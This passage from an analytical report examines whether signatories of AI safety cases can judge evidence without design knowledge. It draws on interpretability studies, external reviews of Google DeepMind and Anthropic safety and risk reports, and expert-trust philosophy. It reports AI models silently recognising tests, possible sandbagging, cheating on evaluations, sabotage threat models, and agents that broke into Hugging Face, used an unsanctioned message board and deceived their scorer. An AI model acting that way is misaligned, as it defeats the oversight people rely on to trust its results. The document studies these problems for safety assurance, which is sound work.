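The lie detectors worked much less well on unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training examples, where the model was instructed to deceive, but 0.67 on other kinds. For lies in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, the detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing. More data or more access sometimes worsened performance on new lies. Goyal and colleagues think this may be because the detectors had fitted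 their training examples too closely.

A signatory who reads that a probe scored 0.99 should ask which lies the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues' experiments can't show whether access to a model's internals makes up for missing design knowledge, because none of their auditors had any. Goyal and colleagues mention training data, documentation and logs as resources that later studies could include.

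### Evidence that doesn't rely on the builders

A strong reason to use interpretability is that the builders' account may be wrong. For instance, the office assistant's engineers may not know which training examples an AI agent added. A search of the assistant's internals doesn't depend on what the engineers know, and it might find signs of the suppressed skill.

A model's internals can also reveal things that a transcript leaves out. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the model had recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The rate was 26% on a popular set of programming problems, but below 1% in real conversations. Even if some of the descriptions are wrong, a gap this large gives a signatory good reason to discount the test results.

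This evidence is only partly independent, however. The developer often trains the tool, chooses which activations to examine and decides what to report. The tool's output may also be misleading. Anthropic found that its autoencoders' descriptions sometimes contained made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

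*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more troubling result from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Researchers deliberately started an autoencoder off with implausible statements. After training, it could rebuild activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Accurate rebuilding is therefore poor evidence that the tool's statements are true, though a developer might offer it as proof that the tool works because it is what the training rewards.

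*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests several tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", evidently caused the error, because it appeared only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

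The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI predictor whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some versions of the predictor were given only the transcript, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The output of the natural language autoencoders explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

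Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games because narrow training often leaves traces of a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. Nothing stands out when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. A real hidden objective might develop gradually throughout training and leave fewer obvious traces, in which case the games would make the tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility about their own models.

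The predictor could not change the activations, because that would have come too close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. Better versions of these tools might also find connections that the current ones miss.

Asking a model to explain itself doesn't seem to replace knowing how it was built. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model could after training on the same data, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

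A cheaper method is to change the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars, and it gives a signatory direct evidence of what causes a behaviour, without access to internals or design knowledge. It works only when someone can find a suitable change to the prompt, which is hard for the questions on which people most want interpretability, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

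### What kind of knowledge it supplies

Interpretability provides some knowledge of what a trained model computes. A probe can show that a layer contains information about whether an answer is a lie, and an intervention can show that an internal pattern affects the answers to certain prompts. The methods available in 2026 still produce only partial findings like these, which give far less knowledge of a model than an engineer learns about a pump from its drawings. A signatory can use such findings to support a narrow claim, or to reject a model once a problem is confirmed, but they are not enough to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

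Interpretability results don't supply design knowledge, although they can help people recover it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the faulty examples paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. They also found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour, so the researchers might have thought of it without looking inside the model. Either way, the researchers needed the training data to confirm the cause.

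## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases found?

Outside reviewers have examined several safety cases and similar reports from AI developers. Some worked almost entirely from published documents, while others could question the developer's staff and read confidential material. Both groups found serious weaknesses. None of the reviewers had built the models, so they were in roughly the position of a signatory who judges evidence without knowing the design. When private information changed their judgement, it was about tests or a staff survey as often as it was about training.

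### A review with little access

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a team led by Stephen Barrett examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme. Scheming here means causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on public documents.

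Google DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It also argues that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, and cites the model's poor results on specially designed tasks as evidence.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid being influenced by the others. The team then checked the logic using Assurance 2.0, listed ways Gemini could cause harm from inside Google, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, contributed to the work, so the review shows what the method can do when experts use it.

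In the first branch of its argument, Google DeepMind claimed that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers tested this claim by looking for people who had caused great harm under ordinary oversight without any stealth. They found two clear examples, and in both a single change got past the normal controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

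CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion of losses or about 100 deaths. The reviewers wrote that definition themselves because Google DeepMind had not provided one. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case is about a model that intends harm, but a model could make the same kind of change on purpose. It might need only enough stealth to make one bad update look ordinary. The reviewers could make this objection using published accounts of the incidents and some understanding of how companies release software, without knowing anything about Gemini's training.

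Barrett's team judged that Gemini's test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The team gave the same grades to the corresponding claims about situational awareness.

The team did not publish likelihood ratios, because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. The two members who did the grading found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. This slightly weakens the case for qualifying signatories by their skill at weighing evidence, since formal weighing seems to have helped the reviewers think without giving them a usable result.

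### What the reviewers could not assess

The reviewers could not tell exactly what system the safety case covered. "AI model" might have meant Gemini alone, or Gemini with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. Google DeepMind did not say how many copies would run or what would happen when it updated the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. Without these details, the reviewers could not judge how well the test results would apply to real use, or whether the evidence was strong enough given the possible harm.

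These gaps mostly concern how people would use Gemini, and an engineer who knew its training data thoroughly might not have been able to fill them either. Design knowledge would have helped more with the reviewers' objection that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which Gemini would hide its abilities during the tests. Someone who knew that training had penalised those abilities, as in the office assistant's case, could have told the reviewers how seriously to take that possibility.

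In one of the countercases, the reviewers argue that testing alone can never justify releasing a model when severe harm is possible. They were judging the evidence from outside, and concluded that they needed to know more about how the developer worked, including evidence about its development process and organisation, as is usual in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. This is close to ONR's demand for "production excellence" in smart devices.

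Barrett's team also noticed that members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance found more of the problems on their first reading. They report a clear correlation but give no figures, and six people are too few to establish much. The observation also cannot show which kind of experience mattered, because it combines knowledge of the technology with practice in judging safety arguments. It fits the ISA Working Group's view that assessors should have both.

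When the reviewers went back to the notes from their first reading, they found several significant doubts that they had never developed in the structured work that followed. One was that Google DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it partly.

The review may also have been too strict. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, but could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. They praised the argument as clearer than most public justifications of new models and considered its gaps typical of the field.

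### Asking the developer about training

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Examples include weakening safety research and planting security holes in code for a future model to use. METR read unredacted drafts and internal documents, and asked staff questions.

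METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the "assurance checklist" that it sent to Anthropic early on. The checklist sets out ten main assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic had to indicate whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. They included the following:

- no training had silently reduced an ability relevant to Anthropic's danger thresholds for autonomy or AI research;
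- the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one visible piece of text and the next;
- training had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception, cheating or sandbagging;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform, even in earlier versions;
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

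The first of these would have exposed the office assistant's suppressed skill, but only if the developer knew about the training examples responsible.

Anthropic had a similar gap in its knowledge about the model's written reasoning. It first said that training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR used the new information in one of its significant objections, arguing that Opus 4 could have learned not to write down misaligned goals, so their absence from its reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.

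This correction is good evidence for dividing competence between outside reviewers and builders. METR had not trained the model and could hardly have discovered the pressure by reading transcripts, but it knew enough about training methods to ask. Anthropic had the records and the staff to find out. If outside reviewers had fully replaced the builders, nobody could have answered the question. Relying on the builders alone is also risky, because their first answer was too reassuring and might have gone uncorrected without an outsider's question.

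METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A developer that wanted to mislead METR might well have got past such a small check.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed more training problems of this kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include cases where grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

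The 2025 review also depended partly on the scale of training. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. METR wanted the estimate because a large jump in scale would have made it riskier to assume that the new model's abilities were close to the old one's, but it could not verify the figure. Anthropic redacted the estimate from its public report, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR regarded these as the only redactions material to its assessment.

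METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues with an earlier draft, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones with the final text.

### Which private information changed METR's judgement

METR published two more reviews in the first half of 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March, covers Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, covers the risk that this model or a weaker one could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In all three reviews, METR tried to mark where private information had affected its opinion. The table lists the clearest cases.

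| Subject | What Anthropic told METR | Review | Effect on METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training may have discouraged the model from writing down bad reasoning | October 2025 | Strengthened a significant objection |
| Training | How far the scale of training had increased for Opus 4 | October 2025 | Supported METR's view of the model's limited abilities |
| Training | Results of a scan of the training environments | March 2026 | Reduced an objection from significant to minor |
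| Training | How training changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | March 2026 | Supported a minor objection |
| Unclear | Why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models | March 2026 | Removed a minor objection |
| Tests | Faults in a test of secret side tasks | March 2026 | Slightly less worry about that test, slightly more about others |
| Tests | The model generally wrote down its reasoning when it cheated on one test | March 2026 | Removed a minor objection |
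| Tests | A poor score on a test of rare, deliberate failures | March 2026 | Removed a minor objection |
| Staff survey | One of 16 people never directly answered the main question | May 2026 | Added a significant objection |
| Staff survey | The wording of the questions and the possible answers | May 2026 | Added significant and minor objections |
| Internal use | How staff used the model, its capability scores and examples of its mistakes | May 2026 | Lowered METR's estimate of the risk |

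Four of the eleven items are about training, six are not, and one could be either, because METR does not say what caused the change in refusals. Private information is therefore quite different from design knowledge. A signatory inside the company could have had most of the items in the lower half of the table without knowing how the model was trained.

A developer might recover design knowledge that no single person has by scanning its training environments. A training environment is a task, such as fixing a program, with an automatic way of scoring the model's attempts. If some environments reward a model for gaining power or resources, it might learn to seek them elsewhere. Anthropic had an AI model scan the environments for such incentives. METR at first found the information about the scan inadequate. Anthropic then shared more details of the results, a human review and some further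 scans, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Staff had done a basic check that these did not look more worrying than the rest.

METR became less concerned but still recommended using several different AI models for such scans and having people verify their judgements. A single model could miss something important, or a misaligned one could hide it. A signatory who received only the summary "the scan found no serious problem" might not think to ask about the missing 4%.

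Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities. Private information about the differences between the models made METR more doubtful. METR compared what Anthropic had told it about training with its own measurements of the models' abilities, and concluded that the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6. A signatory can't tell from test results alone whether an earlier model's behaviour is good evidence about a new one. The public can't check METR's conclusion, because METR reworded this objection before publication to reveal less about the changes.

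### How much the redactions mattered

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, four of them to protect intellectual property. In March, METR wrote that the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions. This is consistent with the table, since most of the changes listed there came from correspondence, and none of the private information changed METR's overall verdict on Opus 4.6.

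METR's main objections in March came from public evidence and its own tests. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. It also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that these counts are not a fair comparison because it had used different equipment and checks for the two models. An assessment that missed some kinds of misbehaviour may have missed worse ones, so METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

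### A survey of sixteen employees

The May review is a good example of judging evidence without design knowledge. Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

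According to Anthropic's public documentation, three people at first called this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel some pressure to change an answer when their employer asks about it, especially if the employer asks only those who gave the worrying answer. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure from Anthropic's summaries of these conversations.

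Anthropic also showed METR the questionnaire. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people towards reassuring answers.

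Anthropic then disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the main question. In its summary of the original review, METR says Anthropic had counted this missing response as negative. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

To find these faults, METR needed to understand surveys and have access to the questions and replies. Knowing how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 would not have helped with any of them. However, METR also found a gap in the argument that is much easier to see with knowledge of how AI research works. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could still speed up progress dramatically by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

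### Evidence that arrived after release

METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the fact that it knew of no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science during months of public use. In March, it had also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

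A signatory who approves a model before its release does not have this evidence. METR's verdicts therefore do not show that someone skilled in judging evidence could have reached the same conclusion before signing. A developer could gather some of this evidence by releasing the model to a few users first, but someone would still need to approve that smaller release.

A few weeks without failure are also limited evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four weeks without failure, taken alone, justify only a 50% chance of another four without failure. This estimate is too pessimistic for common problems, because a popular model has a vast number of conversations in that time. It may be about right, or even too optimistic, for sabotage by a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

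The May review also shows why it matters whether a signatory is approving the safety case or the model. METR believed that Opus 4.6 was safe in the relevant sense but that Anthropic's report failed to show it. In that situation, a signatory who approves the safety case should refuse, whereas one who approves the model could sign. But approving the model despite an inadequate case comes close to assuming that it is safe anyway, as people did with the Nimrod.

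### A review with much more access

METR's later reviews had very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 risk report. As with the March and May reviews, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

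A second team spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trained its models, and interviewed the people who built them, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic had said that its models had not reached an early warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

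METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Its best estimate was that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because the range includes values both above and below the twofold threshold, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed it by October, let alone by July.

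Access to unpublished evidence seems to have changed some reviewers' minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thinks someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Those scores are behavioural evidence, so an outsider could have interpreted them without design knowledge if Anthropic had published them.

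METR then needed knowledge of training to explain the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Someone with the models' scores but no figures for training compute could not have ruled that out.

METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In March, by contrast, the redactions had mattered little. As reviewers get deeper access, their work may become harder for others to check, because more of it will depend on information the developer won't release.

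### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside investigators had much less freedom after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to try to understand how the agents had behaved and cooperated.

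Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation's terms as narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that OpenAI defined which days counted as part of the incident. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in their report.

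They still learned that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board and had found a way to cheat on their test within four hours. It is harder to learn from such records why the agents were inclined to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations of serious incidents to ask how an agent's motives arose from its training and the conditions of its use. The logs can show that an agent tried to deceive the program that scored it, but the reason may be the rewards it received months earlier.

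### Were the reviewers right?

Nobody knows the correct verdict in any of these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been unable to scheme even if Google DeepMind's argument had all the faults that Barrett's team found. Opus 4.6 has caused no known catastrophe, but a dangerous model could also have caused none by luck.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. A reviewer who agreed every time would have the same record on that question. METR's detailed objections are better evidence of its skill, because Anthropic accepted several of them and corrected its reports, but they can't show how many problems METR missed.

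The critical review of Google DeepMind and the more favourable reviews of Anthropic covered different questions, companies, models and types of risk, so their different verdicts should not be attributed to access. Barrett's team asked whether the published argument justified a release. METR asked both this and whether it believed the conclusion. On the first question, their views were closer than their verdicts suggest, because METR also found important parts of Anthropic's reasoning inadequate.

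None of the reviews compared people with and without design knowledge on the same case. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed some of the same risk reports as METR, and comparing their findings might give some idea of what insiders notice that outsiders don't. But the insiders work for the company whose report they are judging, so if they raised fewer objections, it could be because they knew more or were less willing to object.

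## Is judging evidence without design knowledge a real competence?

The reviews of AI safety cases can't settle whether judging evidence is a competence in its own right, but other fields offer some evidence. Philosophers have long asked how people can rationally rely on experts whose work they can't check. Sociologists have tested whether outsiders can learn to judge a field without practising it. Defenders of signatories who don't know the design probably have their best case in the approval of medicines, and critics in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

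### Trusting people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig believes many things for which he has no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layman has good reasons to think that the expert has them, the layman has good reasons to believe it too. But the layman's reasons are of a different kind. A cardiologist's reputation is evidence that she understands hearts, not about the condition of any particular heart.

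Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. A safety case for a large AI model is similar, because no signatory could redo all the work behind it. Requiring signatories to personally understand everything would disqualify the builders too.

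This gives the proposal only limited support, because Hardwig defends deferring to experts, whereas the proposal calls for someone who weighs the experts' evidence, and he doubts that laymen can do that. He thinks a layman can raise an objection, but only the experts can decide whether it is a good one. A signatory who followed this advice would have to accept the engineers' answer to every question, and so would provide little check on their work. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer when the experts are lying, are covering for their colleagues or have an interest in the outcome. He adds that bias matters more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument and find the fault. A signatory without design knowledge is therefore especially exposed to biased colleagues.

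Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the signatory of the office assistant's safety case trusts the head of safety, who trusts the training team, who trust an AI agent's summary of the training examples it added. If nobody has looked at the examples, as would be normal under full replacement, the chain ends with the agent, and everyone above it needs a good reason to think its summary is accurate.

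### How a novice can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thinks a layman's trust need not be blind. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other without becoming an expert too, and he lists five cues the novice might use. The table applies the cues to two kinds of expert that he didn't discuss.

| Cue | If the experts are AI systems | If the experts work for the developer |
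|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Weak, because models write fluently on either side | Useful if somebody argues the other side |
| Agreement from other experts | Weak among copies of one model | Weak among colleagues who use the same data |
| Ratings and credentials | Weak, because a new model has few | Better for engineering than for AI safety |
| Interests and biases | Unclear, because the model's goals may be in dispute | A strong reason for caution |
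| Track record | Good on questions with checkable answers | Good if the company kept past predictions |

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are technical. Goldman suggests comparing how two experts handle objections instead. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. This warning applies even more to language models, which can answer almost any objection quickly and smoothly. A signatory can still check whether an answer addresses the objection, but a safety case written by one company may include no opposing expert.

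Agreement between experts is easy to overrate. In an invented example, an expert calls a model safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, so the expert's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. A signatory who was 80% confident should become about 92% confident. Approval from a second, fully independent expert of the same quality would raise this to about 97%. If the second expert simply repeats the first one's opinion, the figure stays at 92%. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds something only if

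P(second approves | first approves, model safe) > P(second approves | first approves, model unsafe).

In other words, the second expert must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Ten copies of a language model that all read the same summary may fail this condition, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the others. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a signatory who knows that the ten reviewers are copies has a specific reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

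To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Suppose half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable report. Then at least 90% of the bad drugs in the company-funded group did not receive one, so the absence of an unfavourable report has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. For the nonprofit group, the ratio could be as high as about 4.2. The comparison may be unfair to the companies, which might have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A signatory inside an AI developer faces a similar difficulty with nearly every adviser, because most of them gain from a release.

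Goldman thinks track records may be the best cue. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance but can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, engineers who correctly predicted how earlier models would fail have earned some trust, and so has an AI agent whose reports on its own code proved accurate when people checked them. Track records are less useful for claims about rare disasters, because a long wait without one is only weak evidence of how likely one is. An AI agent might also report accurately only where it expects somebody to check, and the developer will probably replace it with a new version before it has much of a record.

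All five cues help a signatory decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but they don't reveal a problem that neither expert has mentioned. The novice's other option is to settle the technical question personally, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes as extremely unpromising because the experts have the advantage of their training.

A signatory chosen for skill in judging evidence need not be a complete novice, though. Goldman distinguishes experts who know the right answers to a field's main questions from experts in a weaker sense, who know the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. The signatory would be an expert in this weaker sense. That is real knowledge, but a person can have it and still be largely wrong about whether a model is safe.

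### Discussing work without doing it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, are more optimistic about outsiders. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it as its practitioners do, which people learn through long conversation with them. They argue that interactional expertise can be as good as a practitioner's understanding for making technical judgements, and that peer review would be impossible without it.

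They test the idea with an imitation game, in which an outsider answers questions while pretending to be a practitioner. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports a game in which he and a gravitational physicist each answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine researchers in the field then tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven were unsure, and the other two chose Collins.

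The game made things easier for Collins in some ways. Collins and Evans acknowledge that it excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers also had to edit the answers to remove obvious signs of style. With so many judges unsure, seven questions may have been too few to distinguish anybody.

Collins later took a more elaborate test of eight technical questions, as did gravitational wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. He scored about as well as the gravitational wave physicists and markedly better than the other groups. He also marked the test, and his marking was much closer to the specialists' than the other groups' marking was. The marking result is more relevant to signatories, because their job is to judge other people's answers. But both results come from one man, who had followed the field since 1972.

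Other imitation games have involved people with colour blindness and people with perfect pitch. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could not tell people fluent in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who lacked that fluency. This suggests that the skill is real and that general intelligence and good reading are no substitute for it. The finding fits the impression of Gemini's external reviewers that their more experienced members found more of the problems.

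A disagreement from 2000 shows the skill in use. Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational wave detectors four kilometres long, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary low level of noise, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", an arrangement that the large detectors would use because they needed more light. It hadn't. Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, but he expected only noise that engineers could remove with hard work.

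Collins had found a difference between the system people had tested and the one they meant to build. A signatory should look for such differences, but to find this one Collins needed to know how the prototype had run and how the large detectors would differ from it. He also based his argument on that of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. In effect, he had picked up design knowledge by talking to the designers. His question also didn't settle who was right about the noise. When Collins later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

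In these terms, a good AI signatory would have contributory expertise in assessing safety arguments and interactional expertise in training models. Someone with only the contributory expertise would be roughly where Collins was when he first met the physicists. It is also easy to overestimate one's interactional expertise. Collins and Evans observe that a clear explanation of physics can make readers think they understand it when they don't, and a well-written safety case could easily have the same effect on a signatory. They also worry that people will use the term to claim authority without showing that they have the expertise. Critics think the concept itself encourages this. *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level.

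Collins and Evans also suggest that an outsider's interactional expertise will decay or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they want the idea tested. This would be a serious problem for full replacement. The first signatories might have learned about training from engineers who did it themselves. Their successors would have fewer such engineers to talk to, and might learn mostly from AI systems or from people who supervise those systems.

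### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Drug regulators routinely act on evidence about a drug's effects without fully knowing what causes them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't fully understand how it steadies mood. Defenders of the proposal can reasonably ask why an AI model should have to be better understood than lithium.

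The main evidence for a new medicine is usually a randomised controlled trial, whose logic a reader can follow without knowing any chemistry. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to a dummy pill. Over the next year, 50 patients in the first group relapse and 100 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one trial in 10,000.

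An AI developer could run a similar trial by randomly giving half of its customers the new version of the office assistant, leaving the other half with the old one, and counting the passwords each version leaks. This would be good evidence about which version leaks more in ordinary use. But a safety case usually has to show that a model is safe enough, and a model can leak less than its predecessor and still leak too much. The trial would also miss any disaster too rare to happen during it.

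Trials also depend on the product staying the same. AI models have an advantage over pills here, because every copy of a model's weights can be identical, but they lose it whenever the developer retrains the model or changes its tools.

The biggest difference from a drug trial is that a language model can try to pass its test. Knowing who received the drug may influence patients and doctors, so a good trial hides this from both. Hiding a test from a language model is much harder, because current models can often tell evaluations from real use. A trial among real customers avoids artificial tests, but a model that would cause harm only when a rare opportunity arose would still do well in it.

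The comparison with medicines is also weak because regulators have the equivalent of design knowledge, even when they don't know how a drug works. The manufacturer has to tell them what the drug contains, how it makes the drug and how it checks each batch, and provide results from laboratory and animal studies. Specialists in chemistry and manufacturing examine this material while doctors and statisticians examine the trials, which is much closer to dividing the competences among reviewers than to replacing design knowledge with skill in judging evidence. Lithium is therefore a poor precedent for approving something when nobody knows how it was made, although it is a good one for approving something whose workings nobody fully understands.

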